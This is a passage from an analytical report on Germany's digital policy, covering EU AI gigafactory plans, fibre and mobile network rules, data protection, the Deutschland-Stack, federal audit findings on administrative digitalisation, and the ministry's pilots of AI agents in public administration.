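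Running around the clock, the site would use about 1.8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. That is a lot for one grid connection, but less than half a percent of German consumption.

The cost is less certain. The European Commission expects each gigafactory to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). The first stage in Munich cost about €1 billion, so ten times as many chips would cost about €10 billion at the same price. A larger buyer should get better prices, so the actual cost is probably between these estimates. Even at €4 billion, the €2 billion of public money would cover no more than half.

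Each AI gigafactory would be roughly four times as powerful as the largest data centres now running in the EU, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026). All seven together would more than double the EU's AI computing power.

The German gigafactory would be modest by world standards. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at 946 megawatts, not counting cooling. The German site would have about a fifth of that power. If all seven European sites were built at their minimum size, together they would have 600,000 chips and draw about 1,080 megawatts, slightly more than Colossus 2. They would open in 2028 or later, by which time the biggest American sites will probably have grown.

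Stan points out that the chips would still come from American companies. A gigafactory can reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud providers, which is the EU's stated aim, but it would not make Europe independent of American hardware.

### Computers that do not count

None of Germany's existing supercomputers fulfils the gigafactory pledge. The best known, JUPITER in Jülich, is one of Europe's first exascale supercomputers, which can perform at least a billion billion calculations a second. Earlier governments planned it, and it belongs to an older EuroHPC programme that mainly serves researchers. The EU also supports 19 smaller "AI factories", which help start-ups and small firms use AI. A gigafactory must have three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful of these.

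The Munich plant is private. Telekom opened it in February 2026 and had sold all its capacity by November. Schindera says in Telekom's announcement, *AI sovereignty for Germany and Europe*, that the plant's chips increase Germany's AI computing power by around 50%. Customers include Siemens and Daimler Truck, and developers are training the German language model Soofi there. Telekom is spending just under €250 million on the expansion and is already planning a third stage.

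This is good evidence that German industry will pay for nearby computing power, but weaker evidence that a gigafactory would find enough customers, since it would need several times as many. Ferri Abolhassan, who runs Telekom's IT subsidiary T-Systems, described finding them as the real work.

The Schwarz Group plans a much larger project, a data centre in Dummerstorf in the eastern state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern. Hesse (2026) reports in *Deutschland bekommt ein neues KI-Rechenzentrum für 5,6 Milliarden Euro* that the group wants to invest €5.6 billion and reach 240 megawatts by 2033, if it gets the permits. In the long run, the site could have a power connection of up to one gigawatt. It would match a gigafactory in power and fit the coalition's wish for data centres in eastern Germany, but it would count as one of the "European AI gigafactories" that the parties promised only if it also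 won a place in the EU programme.

### The grid connection

Developers can often build a data centre faster than a grid operator can build the substation and lines to supply it. They also struggle to find out where the grid has spare capacity. The coalition parties therefore promised a digitalisation drive among grid operators and more transparency about available connections. They wanted authorities to interpret the rules for data centres more practically, and to change them if necessary. They also wanted to make it easier for data centres to feed waste heat into district heating.

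These promises concern conditions and set no target for megawatts or connection times. The government has been working on a data centre strategy, which Bitkom counted as under way in April 2026. In November Wildberger called for a clear strategy to secure the computing power Germany needs.

Telekom's Höttges said that neither the site nor the power supply was holding back his gigafactory. His fellow manager Abolhassan said that investors offer money, land and even electricity, then ask whether the plant will find enough customers. Their view deserves weight because Telekom has just built an AI data centre in a big city. However, that centre's 20 megawatts is a tenth of what a gigafactory needs, and a company of Telekom's size has more choice of locations than most. Better information about the grid would probably help smaller developers more.

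### Fibre and mobile networks

One of the faster successes was an amendment to the Telecommunications Act, which came into force at the end of July 2025, less than three months after the government took office. Under the amendment, building fibre and mobile networks is in the "overriding public interest" until the end of 2030. When an authority weighs a new mast or cable against other interests, such as nature conservation or the protection of a historic building, the network should normally take priority.

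This makes permits easier to get, but it does not pay for digging or bring cables from a building's cellar to its flats. The parties' promise of fibre in every rented home requires that indoor cabling.

Fibre coverage figures can leave out the last stretch from the street to the home. The industry counts "homes passed", where fibre runs along the street and a household could order a connection, separately from "homes connected", where the line reaches the building or flat. The number of homes connected is the better test of the pledge. By mid-2025 fibre passed roughly half of Germany's homes, and considerably fewer were connected.

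The coalition's motto for network building is "market before state", so companies should lay fibre wherever it is profitable and the government should subsidise the rest. The parties promised adequate funding for this, and most of the BMDS's money from the special fund goes to broadband. They also promised to make digital applications for building permits compulsory and to keep raising the minimum standard for broadband connections.

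The switch from copper to fibre is more delicate. Telekom owns the old copper telephone network, over which millions of households still get their internet. Running two networks is expensive, but many customers see no reason to change while copper works well enough. Telekom's competitors fear that it will switch off copper quickly where it owns the fibre and slowly where they own it. Any decision will help some and hurt others, and the coalition parties said only that they were aiming for a concept friendly to both the market and consumers.

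The parties promised to keep strict mobile coverage requirements when the state allocates radio frequencies, and to make it possible to check them against what users actually experience. This could matter because a map can show coverage where a phone has no usable signal. The state-owned company that supports masts in areas without coverage will continue operating at least until it has finished its approved projects.

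### The AI country of 2030

In the coalition agreement, the parties aimed to raise Germany's potential growth, the rate the economy can sustain over time, to clearly above one percent. The government set a more ambitious goal for AI in its High-Tech Agenda of July 2025, which aims to generate ten percent of economic output with AI by 2030. It is unclear how this share would be measured. If a car maker uses AI to test its software, for example, statisticians could count the value of the whole car, the software or only the hours saved.

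Euronews' *KI-Land bis 2030* (2026) reports that Wildberger wants Germany to be an "AI country" by 2030 and that he wants to bring people along. This adds a date to the "AI nation" goal but still gives no criterion for judging whether Germany has met it.

The government's digital summit in Berlin in November 2026 was almost entirely about AI. Its motto called for "secure, sovereign and competitive" AI. In his speech, Wildberger divided people into a "Team Yes" and a "Team No", counted himself in "Team Yes" and invited everyone to join it. He wants far-reaching deregulation and sees AI as a new engine for the economy, including in the public sector.

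In *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission*, Menhard (2026) sharply criticises the summit, writing that the organisers had either not invited civil society groups or moved them to side events, and that hardly anyone asked whether AI was the right solution to a given problem. Kai Dittmann of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation, said everyday questions were missing, such as how easily people can reach an authority online and whether it protects their privacy. He did not want company bosses on a state-funded stage to be the main ones deciding who benefits from AI.

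Jutta Horstmann of the Open Source Business Alliance, an industry association, welcomed the government's interest in AI but found the discussion largely empty. She thinks pushing for more AI without saying what it is for creates justified scepticism and fear. She also argues that users gain full control only with open-source models and applications. According to Menhard, nobody in the government explained whether "sovereign" AI meant a model developed in Europe or an open one from anywhere. She writes that the main result so far of Germany's partnership with Canada on sovereign technology is the purchase of the German start-up Aleph Alpha by Cohere, a Canadian company whose models are closed.

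What the government should buy depends on whether "sovereign" AI means control over data and operations or independence from foreign technology. A gigafactory full of American chips can provide only the first.

In a dpa interview on 1 December (*Digitalminister im Interview*, Ostfriesen-Zeitung), Wildberger said that digital sovereignty did not exclude partnerships with the United States. He said it meant building secure systems in which Germany controls its own data, while also developing key European technologies.

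He also said that growth rates beyond the "four or five percent" in forecasts were entirely realistic and could bring many new jobs, provided that Germany used AI far more widely to create value. So far, he said, the country has been too slow. His growth figure is very optimistic, given that the governing parties had set out to raise potential growth clearly above one percent, and he gave no date for reaching it.

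Telekom wants the state to buy more computing time. Wildberger instead emphasized that every part of the economy, as well as the state, had to speed up the use of AI, and that Germany needed many more new companies alongside its established industries. This is a reasonable case for AI adoption in general, but it does not solve the problem of a gigafactory with too few guaranteed customers.

He was more open to doubts about the social effects of AI than his "Team Yes" speech suggests. He thought it was too early to debate a universal basic income, since growth had to come first and should then pay for helping people through the change. But he acknowledged that some industries were already hesitating to hire because machines do certain tasks better. He called young people's entry into work the greatest social challenge of the AI age and said it needed new concepts and "a different contract".

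## Data rules and the modernization of the state

The coalition's pledges on data are less firm than those on chips and fibre. The CDU, CSU and SPD wanted a single data code (*Datengesetzbuch*), but in the coalition agreement they committed only to laying the groundwork for one, and only for suitable rules (p. 69).

EU law is the main obstacle to a German data code. The most important rules on data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Data Act, are EU regulations, so Germany cannot change them and can copy them into a national statute only to a limited extent. A German code could collect the remaining rules, such as those on health, mobility and research data, which the parties also promised to modernize. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed merging several EU data laws as part of the Digital Omnibus. That would consolidate some of the rules at EU level, which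 gave German drafters a good reason to wait.

The parties also adopted the principle "public money, public data" and promised a legal right to open data from state bodies "where possible". When the coalition took office, federal authorities already had to publish much of their raw data, but nobody could sue for it. The previous coalition of SPD, Greens and FDP had promised a legal right in 2021 but collapsed before creating one. A federal law would cover only federal bodies, while the states and municipalities hold much of the data that people want, such as building plans and local transport data. The parties did not say whether "public money" includes publicly funded research institutes and companies, which often have trade secrets. The parties also want data trustees, neutral bodies that manage access, to build confidence in how others handle data.

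On page 65, the coalition agreement commits the government to bringing data protection supervision together under the federal data protection commissioner. On page 70, it describes this only as an aim, "in the interest of business". Each state currently has its own authority, which supervises the firms based there and the state's own public bodies. A company with sites in several states can therefore get different interpretations of the same EU regulation.

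The GDPR would allow Germany to centralize data protection supervision, since it lets each country have one supervisory authority or several. The main obstacle is the states, which would lose staff and influence. A federal commissioner could also hardly supervise their schools and police forces without a constitutional amendment. The parties also promised to write the conference of federal and state data protection authorities into law so that it can set common standards. That pledge is sensible, but it makes most sense if the states keep a large share of the supervision.

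Two further promises depend on the EU. The parties want the GDPR to exempt small firms, clubs and low-risk uses such as a tradesman's customer list, a change only the EU can make. For state services, they want to replace consent with a right to object. Under the GDPR, silence is not consent, so parliament would have to give authorities another legal basis for using the data.

### A family applies for parental allowance

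Parental allowance (*Elterngeld*) replaces part of the income of parents who stay at home with a baby. To apply, they normally have to prove who they are, that the child exists and what they earned. In the digital state that the coalition has in mind, an application would work roughly like this:

1. The mother opens the form on her phone and identifies herself with the EUDI wallet.
2. The benefits office retrieves the birth record and income data from the registers that already hold them.
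3. The office calculates the allowance and sends the decision to her digital mailbox.

The second step is the once-only principle. The parties promised to ban authorities from collecting the same data twice and to require them to share it. They want to drop the application for child benefit, a separate monthly payment, so that parents automatically receive a notice after the birth.

The Deutschland-Stack is supposed to supply shared software so that thousands of offices do not have to buy or build their own. The Federal Court of Audit (Bundesrechnungshof) describes the stack's main parts in its report of 31 July 2026, *Verwaltungsdigitalisierung*.

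| Part | Task | Responsible | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online function of the identity card | Proves identity | Interior ministry | In use |
| EUDI wallet | Proves identity and stores documents on a phone | BMDS | In development since 2024 |
| NOOTS | Retrieves data from registers | BMDS | In development since 2025 |
| FIT-Connect | Passes data between authorities | FITKO | In use |
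| Shared mailbox | Delivers letters and decisions | FITKO | Design work since mid-2025 |
| Deutschland-Stack | Combines these and other parts | BMDS | First version planned for early 2028 |

EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. NOOTS, the system for exchanging data between registers, matters more to the family, but the auditors give no launch date for it. With a wallet but no NOOTS, the mother could identify herself in seconds but would still have to photograph her payslips.

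Germany has barely begun exchanging register data. *Behörden-Digimeter 2026* (Büchel, Gruben and Röhl, 2026) found only one public service nationwide that fills in data from registers. That service is itself a simple query of the residents' register, so it is hard to count as progress. Germany ranks second to last in the EU on pre-filled forms.

### 823 of 7,509 services

The Initiative Neue Soziale Marktwirtschaft, a business lobby group, commissioned the study from Büchel and colleagues at the Institut der deutschen Wirtschaft (IW), an economic research institute close to employers. But the study uses the government's data, and its counting method is stricter and better than the old official one.

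A 2017 law required authorities to put 575 bundles of services online by the end of 2022. The official dashboard used to count a bundle as done if a single service in it was online, even when the bundle contained hundreds. Büchel and colleagues counted the services individually and found that 823 of 7,509, or 11%, were available online throughout Germany in January 2026. Even this count is generous, because it includes services for which people still have to send some documents by post.

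The federal government had put 36% of its 1,668 services fully online, documents included, compared with 14% of the 5,146 state and municipal services. A state or municipal service could count towards the 14% even if only one town offered it. Only 18 of the 823 services available nationwide came from the states and municipalities.

The BMDS was eight months old at the time, so the count mostly reflects the work of earlier governments. It is a useful baseline for judging what the ministry achieves by 2029.

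Parental allowance is one of the better cases. The state of Bremen developed an online application that the other states could adopt, and by January 2026 parents could use it almost everywhere. The exceptions were Lower Saxony, where 96% of municipalities offered it, and Brandenburg, where only 31% did. Bremen also led the development of online registration for skilled trades, which consists of 32 separate services. Bremen and six other states had put about 90% of these services online, Baden-Württemberg 5%, and Hesse and Saxony-Anhalt none.

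### Why the states have to agree

Wildberger cannot order Hesse to adopt Bremen's software, because under the Basic Law the states carry out most federal laws themselves and decide how to organize their offices. Article 91c allows the federal and state governments to cooperate on IT, but a state can usually decline.

On page 59 of the coalition agreement, the parties promised to start amending this article in consultation with the states. The amendment would allow the federal government to regulate digital procedures and standards, run IT systems and offer them to the states for shared use. The federal government would also take over the execution of selected tasks that are easy to standardize and automate. An authority in Brandenburg could then receive a finished system instead of finding the money and staff to introduce one.

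The amendment needs two thirds of the votes in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat. The coalition has 328 of the 630 seats in the Bundestag and needs 420 votes. Even with all 85 Greens it would be seven votes short, so it would also need support from the Left or the AfD, and the CDU has resolutions against cooperating with either. In the Bundesrat, the states would have to vote to give up some of their power. Many might gladly agree if the federal government also paid, since small municipalities struggle to run modern IT.

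Until then, the federal government has to negotiate with the states. On 4 December 2025, Merz and the heads of the state governments agreed on a joint modernization agenda with over 200 measures, according to the Bundesregierung (2026). The IT Planning Council (IT-Planungsrat), in which the federal and state governments decide on shared IT, sorted the measures by responsibility. Its *Föderale Modernisierungsagenda* (2026) lists 118 measures that need action from both levels of government, 97 for the federal government and only eight for the states alone.

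The BMDS (2026) reports that work had begun on all 60 of the agenda's short-term measures by 25 June 2026 and that 15 were complete. That is decent progress after half a year, though many of the measures concern faster planning and permits rather than software.

### €16 billion, 8% and 24 hours

The parties set several measurable targets. The largest is to cut the cost of bureaucracy for business by 25%, or about €16 billion, which implies a total cost of around €64 billion. They also want to cut the wider cost of compliance for firms, citizens and authorities by at least €10 billion.

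In a New Year letter in January 2026, the BMDS put the gross relief from measures adopted by the cabinet at around €8 billion. This figure is not comparable with the €16 billion because it does not subtract the cost of new rules. Cabinet measures that require a law also save firms nothing until that law passes, and some of the relief may go to citizens and authorities rather than business. The parties promised to publish each ministry's progress every year, which would make a proper comparison possible.

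The coalition parties also promised to cut staff by at least 8% by 2029, or about 2% a year from 2026, in the ministries, the Bundestag's administration and "certain" subordinate authorities. They did not name the authorities or set a baseline date, so the government has some freedom in choosing what to count. The BMDS is still growing. This need not break the promise, but other departments have to cut more posts to make up for the new ones.

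The coalition parties promise on pages 4 and 57 of their agreement that founders will be able to set up a company within 24 hours. To keep this promise, the government has to connect notaries, tax offices and trade offices, which now often ask founders separately for the same information. The parties also promised automatic data exchange between these offices. This is the once-only problem on a smaller scale, made harder because tax and trade offices belong to the states and municipalities. The BMDS has made company formation one of its 23 "lever projects", the priority projects in the federal modernization agenda.

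### Two accounts of the same year

The cabinet adopted the BMDS's *Modernisierungsagenda* (2025) on 1 October 2025. The agenda covers the federal government's own work, while the later agreement with the states covers joint work. Wildberger told the coalition's members of parliament that the agenda contained more than 80 measures in five fields, drawn from the coalition agreement and proposals from civil society.

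A year later, on 7 October 2026, the cabinet adopted a report on the results. The government saw initial progress but also a need for more work. Five of the 23 lever projects were complete and the other 18 were under way, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung meldet Fortschritte bei Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). In the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Karsten Wildberger* (2026), Rebekka Wiese commented that people might notice the modernization but would not necessarily do so.

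No lever project was idle, and finishing five in a year is faster than the government's general pace on digital policy. But progress on the agenda is hard to check, as the Federal Court of Audit (Bundesrechnungshof) had explained two months earlier in its July report to the Bundestag's budget committee. The court criticised the agenda's targets as vague. One measure, due within six months, was to automate public services with AI, but the agenda did not specify which services or how many, so a single chatbot might have met the target. The measures also had deadlines counted in months but no starting dates, so nobody could tell when one was late.

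The BMDS was supposed to provide a project management tool within four months so that all ministries could record their progress in one place. It had a pilot version by February 2026 and planned regular operation for the autumn. However, it told the auditors that it would put the regular system out to tender by early 2027. Until then, it was advising the other ministries not to use the pilot, because moving more data later would be more complicated. The government therefore probably had to compile its October figures without the tool.

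The ministry defended the agenda as a lean document for steering the government. It promised to get the other ministries to add dates and indicators once the tool was ready.

### Standards for the Deutschland-Stack

The auditors were most worried about the Deutschland-Stack. Companies and authorities are to build its parts separately, so they need to know early which technical standards will apply. The federal and state governments had agreed to settle these standards by 31 March 2026.

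By February the BMDS had drafted 128 standards and technologies. In March the IT Planning Council adopted 49, some of which were not among the 128. The council also identified more than 30 formats and other rules that were still missing. It adopted none of the ministry's proposals for low-code platforms, which let staff build simple applications with little programming. The auditors found it incomprehensible that the ministry's website displayed all 128 without marking the binding ones.

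The BMDS replied that it published drafts early so that others could comment, and that a complete list made no sense in a fast-changing industry. The second point is right, since a government that fixed every technology in 2026 would regret some choices by 2028. But neither point is a reason not to mark which standards were already binding.

Another problem was that the IT Planning Council chose the wallet, NOOTS and other services for the stack before the BMDS had checked whether they met its standards. At a workshop in April 2026, the ministry found that the projects would need changes for which their schedules left no time. In May, a year after the government took office, it produced its first overall plan of milestones, but the plan did not show how the projects depend on one another. Those dependencies matter because the family's mailbox is of little use if the benefits office's software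 cannot connect to it.

The ministry has since set up regular reporting on the platform's core and agreed to give the states a binding plan. About a year and a half remained before the planned launch in early 2028. A first version by then still seems possible because some parts already work, but a complete one would be a surprise.

### 19 refusals

The auditors also examined how the BMDS uses its IT approval power, its veto over other ministries' IT spending. For the 2027 budget, the other ministries submitted more than 3,400 IT projects worth roughly €7.1 billion. By early June, the provisional results for the 3,081 projects subject to approval were:

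| Decision | Projects |
|---|---|
| Approved without conditions | 2,905 |
| Approved with conditions or comments | 157 |
| Refused | 19 |

The low number of refusals could mean that the ministries had planned well, but it could also reflect the deadline for review. Any project the BMDS had not refused within 28 days counted as approved. The BMDS did not manage to examine every project, and it could not tell the Bundesrechnungshof how many had been approved without examination.

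The conditions attached to projects may have little effect, because nobody has decided what happens if a ministry takes the money and ignores them. The 157 projects with conditions or comments are worth about €920 million. The BMDS also favoured two low-code platforms without fully checking them against the stack's standards. One comes from a non-European company, although the standards give preference to European products.

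The BMDS answered that it had never intended to check everything in 28 days. It said it had defined the power broadly to get an overview of federal IT, and would continue its checks after the budget deadline. The auditors doubt that it would still be allowed to impose conditions then, since ministries need to be able to rely on money they have been granted. They recommended concentrating on fewer projects, which seems right, because the BMDS could get a useful overview by asking for a list, without approving thousands of projects that nobody had reviewed.

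### AI agents or better data

The ministry hopes to catch up using AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own. It has funded municipal pilot projects through the Agentic AI Hub programme since March 2026 (Menhard, 2026, *Digitalministerium will KI-Agenten für die Verwaltung*). Thomas Jarzombek, a state secretary at the BMDS, told the Bundestag's digital committee in April that agents were the ministry's "number one topic" in digital administration.

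In his speech of 7 May, published as the Bundesregierung's *Zur Zwischenbilanz des BMDS nach einem Jahr* (2026), Wildberger said that AI checks reduced the effort for complex infrastructure permits by more than 80%. His example was "Spark", an agent that checks within a few hours whether dozens of folders of expert reports and other documents are complete and plausible. If this reduction holds in everyday use, it is a large gain. Permits would not necessarily be issued earlier, though, because much of the time goes into consultations and objections.

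Stefan Kaufmann of Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association behind Wikipedia, thinks the ministry is treating symptoms. German authorities keep most of what they know in documents written for people, such as PDFs and Word files. Kaufmann told Menhard that they should store it as machine-readable data that also records how pieces of information relate to each other. Conventional software could then handle many cases by fixed rules, giving the same answer every time, and officials could trace that answer back to the data. A language model can make things up, and it is often hard to tell how it arrived at an answer.

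The ministry's closest thing to an answer is Jarzombek's earlier argument in committee that agents should make up for the slow digitization of past years and the shortage of staff. On this view, offices cannot wait for decades of files to be restructured.

Both have a point, but for different tasks. Parental allowance follows fixed rules, so ordinary software with good register data is the better choice. A family that disagrees with the result can see how the office calculated it. An expert report on a new railway bridge will remain a long text, and an agent can help an official find the missing page. Language models are improving quickly, which weakens Kaufmann's argument about errors more than his argument about traceability. The danger is that agents will work just well enough for the government to put off the duller work on registers and data formats, which the coalition has also promised.

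AI agents also need common rules. In March 2026 the IT Planning Council had not yet decided how authorities should choose language models, connect them to specialist sources and make their results traceable. Municipalities in the pilot projects are already making some of these choices, and they may have to change their systems later to fit the Deutschland-Stack.
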